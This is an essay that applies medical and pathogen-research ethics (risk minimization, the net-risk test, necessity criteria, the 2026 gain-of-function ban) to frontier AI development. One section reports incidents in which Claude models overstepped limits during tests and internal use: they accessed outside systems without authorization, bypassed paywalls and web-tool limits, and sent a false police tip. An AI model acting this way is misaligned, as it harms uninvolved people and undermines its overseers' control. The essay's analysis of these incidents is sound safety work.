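In the United States, many federal agencies apply a regulation called the Common Rule to the research they fund. It requires a committee called an institutional review board to approve a study before it begins (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks by using procedures that suit a sound design and don't expose people to unnecessary risk. Where appropriate, researchers should use procedures that participants are already undergoing for their own care. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to the participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce.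 University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one it has rejected.

The *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is the standard of the World Medical Association, a federation of doctors' associations around the world, which first adopted it in 1964. It permits research on people only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to the participants. Researchers must minimize those risks and monitor them throughout the study. They may never put the pursuit of knowledge ahead of a participant's rights and interests, even in a public health emergency.

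### Reviewing a trial piece by piece

A clinical trial usually combines treatment with procedures that help only the researchers. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways to review the combination. Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed the first, component analysis. David Wendler and Franklin Miller responded with the second, the net-risk test.

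Net risk is the part of a procedure's risk that is not offset by benefit to the person who bears it. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* explains that doctors treating a patient should not impose any net risk, while researchers may impose some if it is low enough. The net-risk test has four steps:

1. Minimize the risks of every procedure in the study.
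2. Ask whether each procedure's potential medical benefit to the participant makes up for its risks and burdens. If so, the procedure is acceptable.
3. If not, ask whether the net risk is low enough and whether the procedure's value to society justifies it.
4. Add up the net risks of all the procedures and check that the total is not excessive.

Component analysis sorts a study's procedures into therapeutic and nontherapeutic ones, and the study passes only if every procedure meets the requirements for its type. A procedure is therapeutic if researchers can reasonably believe that it may benefit the participant directly. Therapeutic procedures must satisfy clinical equipoise, which means that experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better. They must also be competent care, with risks that are reasonable given the potential benefits to the patient. For nontherapeutic procedures,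 researchers must minimize the risks, and the knowledge they expect to gain must justify the remaining risks. If the participants are vulnerable, the risk from nontherapeutic procedures must also be no more than slightly above minimal.

Suppose 200 cancer patients join a trial in which half receive the standard drug and half a new one. After a month, every patient has a biopsy that the researchers need but that won't affect the patient's treatment. If 1 percent of biopsies cause a serious complication (an invented figure), about two patients will have one.

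Both methods require the researchers to reduce that risk first. Perhaps 40 biopsies would answer the question, and 30 of them could come from patients who need a biopsy for their own care anyway. That leaves ten biopsies done only for research, and the expected number of serious complications falls from two to 0.1.

| | Net-risk test | Component analysis |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | Passes if its potential benefit to the patient makes up for its risks | Passes if experts disagree about which drug is better, it is competent care, and its risks are reasonable for the patient |
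| Research-only biopsy | The 1 percent risk is all net risk, so it must be low enough and the knowledge must justify it | Passes if the researchers have minimized the risk and the knowledge justifies what remains |
| Whole trial | Passes if each patient's total net risk is not excessive | Passes if the drug and the biopsy both pass |

The two methods would probably give the same result for this trial. They could give different results if most specialists thought the new drug was slightly less effective, but poor countries wanted to know how well it worked because it cost a tenth as much. Component analysis would rule out the trial because specialists already favor the standard drug. The net-risk test could allow it if the patients would lose very little and the knowledge was valuable enough.

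They may also differ on whether a promising drug can help to justify a risky biopsy. Under component analysis it can't, because one procedure's benefits never count in favor of another. A later version of the net-risk test, by Annette Rid and Wendler, includes a step for judging whether the benefits of other procedures justify a net risk. Component analysis is more convincing if the researchers could give patients the drug without the biopsy, because the drug's benefits are then a poor reason for taking the biopsy's risk.

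Bernabe and colleagues criticize both methods for mixing up four tasks: gathering information about the risks, judging how serious they are, reducing them, and deciding whether to go ahead. They would leave most of the information-gathering to the trial's sponsor, which knows the drug best, and the final decision to the committee.

### People outside the study

The Common Rule requires researchers to minimize risks to "subjects," the people enrolled in a study. According to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, some writers therefore question whether review boards should consider risks to anyone else. Others reply that researchers have a duty not to harm people, so boards should consider any identifiable and preventable risk to outsiders.

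Even a harmless-looking study can pose serious risks to people outside it. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* mentions a participant who worried that a GPS tracker could create legal trouble for undocumented immigrants traveling with the wearer. Those travelers aren't research subjects, so a review board might not consider them.

The problem is clearest when researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease, because the volunteers could infect their neighbors. Steel (2026) explains in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that American rules set no specific limit on this risk and do not require the neighbors' consent. Steel cites Holly Fernandez Lynch's observation that this is hard to reconcile with the equal moral worth of participants and bystanders.

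*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes several ways to address the risk that volunteers will infect others. Researchers could ask people nearby for consent. They could strictly isolate volunteers until they are no longer contagious, which brings the risk to others close to zero but is hard on the volunteers. Or they could monitor infections in the area and compare the strains with the one they used. Experts who reviewed proposed Zika studies favored requiring the risk to bystanders to be near zero, because bystanders usually can't know about the risk, protect themselves or consent.

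Under the Common Rule, boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge from a study, such as effects on public policy. There is a sensible reason for this, since a board that tried to predict those effects might block a study because it disliked the likely conclusions. But the rule lets a board count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favor without counting the damage people could later do with it. A board that followed this rule could approve training a dangerous AI model as long as the training itself hurt nobody.

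Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson proposed a broader rule in 2015, in writing about dangerous pathogen research. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) summarizes their argument. Evans and his colleagues took three requirements from the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics. Research should benefit society, its expected benefits should exceed its expected risks, and the same benefits should not be achievable by a less risky method. They acknowledged that both documents were written for research on human subjects, but argued that the moral reasons behind them apply to any risky research.

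That argument seems right. Signing a consent form doesn't make a volunteer's life more valuable, so it would be strange if researchers had to avoid unnecessary risks to volunteers but not to bystanders.

### Dividing AI development into parts

A review board looks at each drug, scan and biopsy separately rather than approving "cancer research" as a whole, and a reviewer could look at AI development in the same way.

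| Part of development | Who is exposed | What they get in return | A safer option to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The public, if the model gains dangerous abilities and escapes control or someone steals it | Nothing yet | Training in stages, with a safety check after each |
| Evaluation | Anyone whose systems the model can reach | Nothing directly, though the results may prevent later harm | A simulated network |
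| Internal use | Outsiders, if the model misuses the access that employees give it | Very little, since most of the benefit goes to the company | Fewer permissions, or human approval for risky actions |
| Release | Users and everyone else | Useful services for users, and perhaps better medicine for many people | Release to a few partners first |

Companies already treat the parts of their work separately to some extent. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking steps such as releasing models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, though neither was stopping altogether.

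Dividing development into steps makes it harder to excuse every risk with a large promised benefit. A company can't defend a careless evaluation by pointing to the diseases its model may one day cure, because it could run a careful evaluation and release the same model. It can't release a model without training it, however, so both the benefits and the risks of release count in deciding whether to train.

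Release is the hardest part to classify. It is a little like treatment for a patient who gets a better diagnosis from the model, but all of its risk is net risk for someone who never benefits. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they enroll whole villages or hospitals in a trial. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* says it is unclear how component analysis applies to such trials. The net-risk test seems easier to adapt, because a reviewer could estimate net risk separately for each group.

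Its fourth step is also useful for AI. A single evaluation may pose a tiny risk, but a large developer runs a great many evaluations, so a reviewer should consider their total risk.

### What happened in Anthropic's evaluations

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the system connected to the real internet. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

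Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. In 9 of the 43 runs, Claude went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

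On October 9, Anthropic reported more cases, from both evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorted them into four types. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and said they had "minimal real-world impact."

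In one case, Claude sent a false tip about a homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that the site filtered out the tip as spam before it reached detectives. Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Nothing in the design of the test or task prevented the harm, so avoiding it depended on the site's spam filter.

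Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### Whether safer tests would have worked

The four misconfigured tests clearly violated the duty to minimize risk. Their designers meant them to run offline, so the internet connection exposed outsiders to risk without helping the designers learn what they wanted to know. The connection was a mistake, but researchers also have a duty to check their equipment.

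The British test is a closer case. The data Claude had to find was inside a simulated network, so Claude could presumably have attempted the task offline. The institute may have wanted Claude to have the same tools and information as a real attacker, but it could have supplied many of those in advance. It later stopped giving models internet access by default, which suggests that it can learn much of what it needs without that access.

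Some other cases are harder to judge because Anthropic gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected websites. A copy of the Philadelphia police page could have recorded the same false tip without sending it to anyone. But a copy does not always behave like the original, and a model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it would on the real internet. Evans (2018) argues in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that different experiments can promote the same values. A safer test therefore doesn't have to reproduce the live one exactly, as long as it helps the company prevent the same harms.

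There is a good argument for some live testing. Suppose that a model harms someone in 1 percent of its runs on the real internet, and that a simulated test would harm no one but has a 20 percent chance of missing the problem. A live test of 1,000 runs would harm about ten people but reveal the problem, which the company could then fix. If the simulated test missed the problem and the company released the model, 10 million uses would harm about 100,000 people. The expected number of people harmed is therefore 20,000 with the simulated test and about ten with the live test.

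The company could also run the model on real websites but hold every form and command until an employee approves it. This would reveal most of the same behavior while harming almost no one, so neither of the other tests would be necessary. Anthropic has built a similar safeguard, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

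Cutting off live internet access makes evaluations safer, but it may make release more dangerous if the developer doesn't replace the information that live testing would have provided. The model would then first use the real internet when the public starts using it. The developer has to minimize the risk of the whole process, which sometimes means accepting a small, closely supervised risk early on.

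### Product development or research on people

AI companies could object that they are developing a product, not doing research on people. A carmaker doesn't ask a medical ethics board to approve a new engine. Legally, the objection is largely correct, because the Common Rule defines a human subject as someone about whom a researcher obtains information or biological samples, and an AI developer studying its model isn't usually studying the people the model might harm.

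It is less convincing as a moral argument. Drug companies also develop products, and review boards must still approve their trials. An unnecessary biopsy would be no more acceptable if the trial were called product development. Some writers already want to extend ethics review to projects without conventional participants. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* argues that boards should oversee big-data research even when it recruits no one in person and uses no personally identifiable data.

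The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel gives a fuller reply in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He argues that when people have too little experience with a technology to know its benefits and risks, introducing it into society is a kind of experiment, even if nobody designed it as one. Laboratory tests can't reveal everything, so people learn the rest by living with the technology.

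Van de Poel lists 16 conditions for conducting such an experiment responsibly. One is that there is no other reasonable way to learn about the technology's risks and benefits, which is close to the Nuremberg Code's rule. Others require the people in charge to contain the risks as far as reasonably possible, monitor the results, expand gradually and be able to stop the experiment.

Frontier AI fits this description well. Even its developers have been surprised by what their models did on real websites, and they expect to learn more from wider use. But most new products, including phones and social media apps, are experiments in the same loose sense, and no government could have an ethics board review them all. Van de Poel's account is most useful when the possible harm is severe and people know little about it. In less serious cases, ordinary product safety law is probably enough.

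Gradual expansion has the same weakness as Upshur's rule about trying gentler methods first, because it depends on people surviving the early failures.

### Exposure without consent

Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a patient in a trial can refuse a biopsy or leave the study, and researchers may not punish anyone for withdrawing. By contrast, the police officers who run a tip website never agreed to take part in an AI evaluation, and people cannot opt out of a risk of extinction.

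Medical ethics generally becomes stricter when consent is missing, which weakens the objection that the comparison with medical research fails and its rules don't apply. Under the Declaration, researchers may not enroll people who are able to consent unless they freely agree. They may include people who are unable to consent, such as some unconscious patients, only if the study is likely to benefit them personally or poses minimal risk and burden. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* describes a framework by Miller and Brody that relies less on equipoise but still requires consent. Researchers must avoid excessive risks, and participants must understand that they are volunteering for an experiment.

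These consent rules would stop almost everything if they were applied literally to outsiders. Steel points out that nearly any clinical trial imposes something on its neighbors, even if only more traffic and fewer parking spaces. If each neighbor had a participant's right to refuse or withdraw, any one of them could block the trial or end it. People also can't all have a veto when every option endangers someone, as when driving slightly endangers a pedestrian and staying at home slightly endangers the neighbor downstairs.

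Steel argues that communities give permission differently, through law. In a democracy, people can lobby for laws on research, and researchers who follow those laws have the community's permission. The Common Rule is one such law. This argument gives an AI developer a reasonable answer to someone in its own country who objects to an ordinary risk.

This answer is much weaker for the farmer in Kenya, who has no vote in the United States. It is also weaker where lawmakers have not yet decided what risks developers may take, because following the law then shows only that nobody has forbidden the project. Steel thinks researchers may need to seek a community's consent directly where its institutions are thoroughly illegitimate, though he accepts that research can sometimes proceed without that consent. No institution represents everyone frontier AI might kill, so a developer can't obtain their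 collective consent.

Without consent, the developer therefore can't justify the risk by saying that people chose to take it, but this doesn't give every person a veto. The developer has to rely more heavily on the other conditions, showing that it has minimized the risk, that the people exposed are likely to benefit, and that any remaining risk is very small or has been approved by a body with some authority to speak for them. The near-zero standard from the Zika review is a sensible starting point for evaluations, where outsiders get almost nothing in return. Applying it to the release of a frontier model would be far more demanding, because even a tiny chance of extinction means many expected deaths.

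An independent body with the power to stop a project could partly replace the right to withdraw. Review boards can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm, which protects participants who don't yet know anything is wrong. The Declaration requires an ethics committee to be independent of a trial's sponsor, and the executives who decide on Anthropic's Risk Reports are much less independent of the company than that. An outside board could halt a training run or an evaluation, or order a company to shut down a model on its own servers, but it would have to act before the company published the weights.

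## The no-safer-alternative rule in dangerous pathogen research

Virologists have already asked outside bodies to approve work that could endanger everyone. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new properties, and the ones discussed here make it more transmissible or more virulent. If such a pathogen escaped, it could kill people worldwide who had never heard of the experiment. In 2017 the US government adopted a necessity test for the riskiest of these projects, and in 2026 it largely replaced the test with a ban.

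### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands genetically engineered the virus and then passed it from one ferret to the next. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin built a hybrid of H5N1 and H1N1 flu. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the natural virus did not spread easily from person to person.

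A US biosecurity board first recommended removing key details from both papers, in case publishing them led to the release of a dangerous virus, according to *Experts call for alternatives to 'gain-of-function' flu studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. In March 2012, after the researchers clarified their manuscripts, the board agreed to full publication, though its vote on Fouchier's paper was not unanimous.

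Critics also worried about accidents. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) estimated the risk from a rate of two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in American high-containment laboratories. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years, or 100 laboratory-years, would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.998^100).

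Lipsitch and Galvani put the chance that a laboratory flu infection would spread widely at 10 percent or more. Multiplying 10 percent by the roughly 18 percent chance of an infection during the research program gives about a 1.8 percent chance, or 1 in 55, that the program would cause an infection that spreads widely. In other models they cited, the chance of an outbreak from one infection ranges from 5 to 60 percent, which would make the total between 0.9 and 11 percent.

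If such an outbreak would kill 20 million people (an invented figure), a 1.8 percent chance of it amounts to 360,000 expected deaths. The program would have to save more than 360,000 lives that safer research could not save.

### Fouchier and Kawaoka reply

Fouchier rejected the estimate. He told CIDRAP that the American data covered only 11 infections in seven years, none of which involved a virus, killed anyone or spread to anyone else. He also said that research had never caused a virus pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani answered in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* that the engineered flu viruses would probably spread more easily than the bacteria in the data, and that many laboratory infections in other countries had involved viruses and had spread.

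A record without outbreaks would still be weak evidence that the research is safe. If the true risk is 1.8 percent per program, about 98 programs in 100 will finish without causing an outbreak, so a few decades without one can't show whether the risk is small or zero.

Past laboratory work may also have caused an outbreak. In 1977 an H1N1 flu virus appeared that was genetically identical to one from 1950, as if it had been frozen for 27 years. Lipsitch and Galvani thought a laboratory accident was the most likely explanation. Fouchier called that speculation and suggested that a weakened vaccine strain might have become virulent again, though he agreed that human error brought the virus back.

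The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. Kawaoka said the ferret studies had supported stockpiling vaccines by showing that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, which some experts had doubted. He thought they could also help governments decide which H5N1 strains to make vaccines against. Lipsitch and Galvani replied that the United States had not neglected the threat and had stockpiled tens of millions of doses. They also doubted that the mutations were a reliable warning sign, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus. When other researchers put mutations from the ferret strains into a more recent H5N1 virus, it did not bind to human receptors.

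Lipsitch and Galvani proposed studying single virus proteins and comparing the genes of human and bird flu viruses, neither of which requires making a live virus more dangerous. They also favored work on a universal flu vaccine, which would reduce the need to know which strain was coming. Fouchier considered their research agenda important but thought only experiments with infectious viruses could settle how bird flu adapts to mammals. Kawaoka warned that relying on protein studies and seasonal flu could be misleading, since H5N1 grows faster than seasonal flu and infects different tissues.

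Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that their alternatives might not answer exactly the same scientific question. They thought this didn't matter, because only the lives that research saves can justify putting other lives at risk. The dispute about whether a safer alternative existed was therefore partly about whether it had to answer the same question or only serve the same purpose of saving lives.

### Selgelid's analysis

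In October 2014 the government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It later let some MERS studies continue because they aimed to develop an animal in which scientists could study the disease.

During the review that followed, Michael Selgelid, who also wrote about the necessity condition with Allen, prepared an ethical analysis. He suggested that imposing a risk on people without their consent could count as infringing their liberty, in which case principles like those for quarantine would apply. He compared minimizing research risks to the least restrictive alternative. Other things being equal, scientists should not do a risky study if a safer one would answer the public health question equally well.

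Selgelid used an invented example to show why adding up risks and benefits might not settle whether to do gain-of-function research. In it, without the research, there is a 10 percent chance that bird flu kills 100 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. With the research, better control measures reduce the expected deaths to 9.66 million, even after counting laboratory accidents and misuse. But the research also creates a 0.1 percent chance of an artificial pandemic that kills at least a billion people. Someone who minimizes expected deaths would do the research, while someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome would not.

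He thought reasonable people could disagree about such gambles and that the decision should reflect the public's attitude to risk. He also treated the conditions as matters of degree, as he and Allen later did for public health measures.

### The 2017 framework

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a pass-or-fail test in its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). The framework covered research likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This is a pathogen that scientists have made more transmissible or virulent and that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill.

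Reviewers had to recommend against funding a project if it failed any of eight criteria. The third, a proportionality condition, required the potential benefits to society to justify the risks. The fourth, a necessity condition, required that there be no "feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" at less risk. The others covered matters such as scientific merit, laboratory safety, and ethics.

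HHS already had a similar rule for H5N1 experiments. As Lipsitch and Galvani quoted it in 2014, the rule required that there be "no feasible alternative methods to address the same scientific question" with less risk. The 2017 version added "equally efficacious," so researchers could also reject a safer method because it was less effective.

### The "same question" problem

Evans argued in 2018 that almost no experiment would fail the fourth criterion, because changing the method usually changes the question. For example, if a scientist asks which mutations would make one particular strain spread between mammals, studying separate proteins won't give her exactly the same answer as experimenting on the strain itself. Evans did find an exception for a scientist who wants to know whether an altered surface protein lets a virus bind to human cells. She could use a weakened virus, or perhaps the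 protein by itself.

The biosecurity board had advised reviewers to consider methods that gave "the same or very similar information," which sounds broader. Evans pointed out that similarity depends on what people want the information for. The ferret experiments identified exact genetic changes in a few laboratory strains. Other methods might give less precise results about a wider range of viruses, including some more likely to appear in nature. Those results could be more useful to a health agency monitoring wild birds.

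Evans therefore wanted reviewers to ask what the research was for. Gryphon Scientific, which analyzed the risks and benefits during the pause, found that gain-of-function research was uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals for influenza, and 3 of 13 for coronaviruses. For the other 25 goals, reviewers could have compared it with safer methods, though these weren't necessarily as good. The 12 goals for which it was uniquely useful would suffer if the government stopped the research altogether.

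One objection is that scientists should be free to choose their own questions. Evans agreed that this freedom has value, but noted that ethics rules already limit it when experiments endanger people. Funders also influence which questions scientists can ask by deciding what to pay for.

His main example compares two experiments, each with a 90 percent chance of producing a vaccine and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a pandemic.

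| | Gain-of-function experiment | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved if it works | 10 million | 9.9 million |
| Deaths if it causes a pandemic | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Expected lives saved | 9 million | 8.91 million |
| Expected deaths | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected net benefit | 8.9 million lives | 8.909 million lives |

Both experiments do far more good than harm, so either would pass a test applied to one project at a time. But the alternative's net benefit is greater by 9,000 lives, and Evans thought this was reason enough to prefer it, even if it didn't answer the same question.

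A difference of 9,000 in a total of 8.9 million is too small to show up in any real forecast. A better reason to choose the alternative is that it would make a pandemic 99 percent smaller while losing 1 percent of the benefit. But the alternative would fail HHS's test even if reviewers ignored the words "same question," because it saves slightly fewer people and so isn't "equally efficacious."

Evans made three proposals that officials could use separately or together. HHS could count any scientifically sound experiment with the same aims as an alternative under the fourth criterion. It could make the third criterion comparative, requiring a project to have a better balance of risk and benefit than its alternatives, not just a favorable one. It could also fund studies that ranked types of experiment by risk and worked out when each was justified, gradually building something like case law.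 Only the comparative criterion clearly handles his own example, because it lets reviewers prefer a much safer experiment that is slightly less effective.

### Four reviews

HHS reviewed only four projects under the framework, according to its *Research Reviews*. Two concerned how bird flu viruses spread among mammals. Both had won funding in 2013, before the pause interrupted them, and HHS reviewed them again in 2018. The reviewers found that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. They accepted both projects with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and funding was available again in 2019.

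The reviewers rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two projects, which they received in 2019 and 2024. The earlier project went ahead without that work, and the later one got no funding. The 2019 rejection may have been only partial, since an older version of the HHS record describes some of that project's enhanced-pathogen research as acceptable.

This record fits Evans's prediction but doesn't prove it. HHS does not publish proposals it declines to fund, and its summary doesn't give the reasons for the two refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether either project failed the fourth criterion or one of the other seven. The funding agency also decided which projects to refer, so we can learn little from the four cases about research it never sent for review.

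Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reported that researchers whose work might count as gain of function also complained that the process was slow, opaque and restrictive. Changing policies had delayed or discouraged lower-risk studies too.

### The ban of July 2026

In May 2024 the White House announced new rules that would send more studies for special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described them as narrower than a proposal from the year before. In an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) for the *New York Times*, Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus for clarity but was disappointed that the public still wouldn't get detailed information about the research under review.

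The 2024 rules were due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump rescinded them and suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work. The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

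1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting useful immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

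The 2017 framework contained almost the same list but used it to identify proposals that needed "extra care." The new policy also covers far more organisms, including those that harm only crops or livestock. It retains some weighing of benefits in a footnote, under which a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments should be weighed against its possible harm.

The new policy omits the no-safer-alternative criterion, which makes it stricter in one way and looser in another. A scientist whose project falls under the ban can't avoid it by proving that no other method would work. If a project might fall under the ban, a new independent body checks whether it does, using an assessment of risks and benefits. The policy does not require that assessment to compare the project with safer methods, so a project could pass even if a safer method would achieve the same thing.

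The review body could restore the comparison, because the policy requires it to write its own criteria. Federal agencies had 90 days, until October 18, to establish the body. HHS has announced that a federally funded research center will administer it and promised more details, but the HHS page on research reviews gives no criteria. The 2025 suspension continues until the body and the agencies' guidance are in place.

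### Criticism from both sides

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) welcomed the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has argued that some research is too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). If he is right, there is no reason to ask whether such research is necessary.

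The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the ban's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. His is an argument from necessity, since better laboratories might reduce the risk without giving up the research.

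Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for years, worried that officials could apply these in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). An expert who spoke to Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

Tuberculosis research shows how a broad category can include the wrong projects. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Making the bacterium resistant to a drug to study resistance would produce one of the seven outcomes. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so its escape would be much less dangerous than that of an airborne H5N1 virus.

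### Reviews and bans for AI

A regulator could require every developer to show that a frontier training run is necessary, as HHS did with virologists. A test that asked only whether a safer method could answer "the same question" would rule out as little as one that accepted smarter AI as the goal. The regulator should therefore ask what benefits the public would receive.

The AI regulator should also publish its reasons for each decision, including refusals, after removing dangerous details. HHS's four decisions are too few and too secret to guide anyone. Published reasons could build the kind of case law Evans wanted, and later developers would know which alternatives they had to consider.

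Case-by-case review still depends on reviewers judging well every time. A ban is safer when they would refuse nearly every project anyway and one mistaken approval could cause irreversible harm. The 2026 policy applies this reasoning to mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life. In theory, they could threaten all life on Earth. The closest parallel in AI might be training a model specifically to copy itself onto other people's computers and resist shutdown, and the public would lose very little if that were banned.

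A ban on every model above a certain size would resemble the tuberculosis suspensions more closely, because some large models may be both useful and fairly safe. At a symposium of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the bioethicist Alta Charo said that any threshold for banning or closely reviewing experiments may cover too much or too little, depending on one's point of view. She also said that vague rules may discourage young researchers from entering the field. Banning a few clearly dangerous aims and requiring necessity reviews for other frontier models would reduce both problems.

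Another difficulty with AI is that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas a virologist who sets out to make bird flu airborne knows what she is trying to produce. The 2026 policy has a useful rule for cases where scientists are surprised. If a federally funded project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An AI developer could have the same duty if a model unexpectedly showed a banned ability during training. The policy also lets the review body audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work raises no concern. Similar audits would be a sensible check on developers who assess their own models.

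### When the money is private

The pathogen rules apply mainly to people who want federal money. They can therefore reach researchers abroad, such as Fouchier, who worked in the Netherlands but still needed HHS's approval for his H5N1 research. They also leave a large gap, because the ban does not stop privately funded gain-of-function work. Universities that take federal funds must report such work each year, while the government only "strongly" encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote in the policy, ending all such research would require further legislation.

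A rule that applied only to government-funded work would miss most frontier AI development, because private investors fund most of it. The government could refuse to buy models from developers that skipped a necessity review, but a company with enough other customers could accept the lost sales. To bind every developer, legislators would have to require a license or ban certain projects.

That would restrict developers more than withholding a grant restricts a scientist. Selgelid thought the government needed less justification for declining to fund a study than for censoring it, partly because a scientist without a grant can look for money elsewhere. A law against a private training run therefore needs a stronger justification than the pathogen policy did. But a virus is equally dangerous to the public whoever funds the research, so it is hard to see why only publicly funded scientists should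 have a duty to look for a safer method.

Another gap in the 2026 policy is that it does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a US list of concern is involved. A White House office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Meanwhile, a federally funded team may build an AI model that designs more transmissible viruses, and the ban will apply only when someone seeks federal money to make one of those viruses.

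## Whether narrow AI is an equally effective and safer alternative

A model that designs viruses is narrow AI, meaning AI built for one task or field. So is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which biologists use to study diseases and look for drugs. People who want to halt the development of more capable general AI, which can do most intellectual tasks, often argue that tools like AlphaFold would bring the same benefits with much less danger. Put in terms of the necessity condition, their argument is:

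1. The benefits that justify building more capable general AI are specific goods, such as cures for diseases.
2. Narrow AI can supply those goods about as well.
3. Narrow AI carries less catastrophic risk.
4. Building more capable general AI is therefore unnecessary.

### Proposals for safer AI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans. He calls most other systems "Tool AI". The Go-playing program AlphaGo is intelligent but narrow, a small language model is general but not very capable, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Systems with two of the properties would need careful management.

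Aguirre would cap the computation used to train any model at 10^27 operations, more than any model had used when he wrote, and would also cap how fast models may run. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they were not at fault. They could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could control it, which would make safer designs cheaper to develop.

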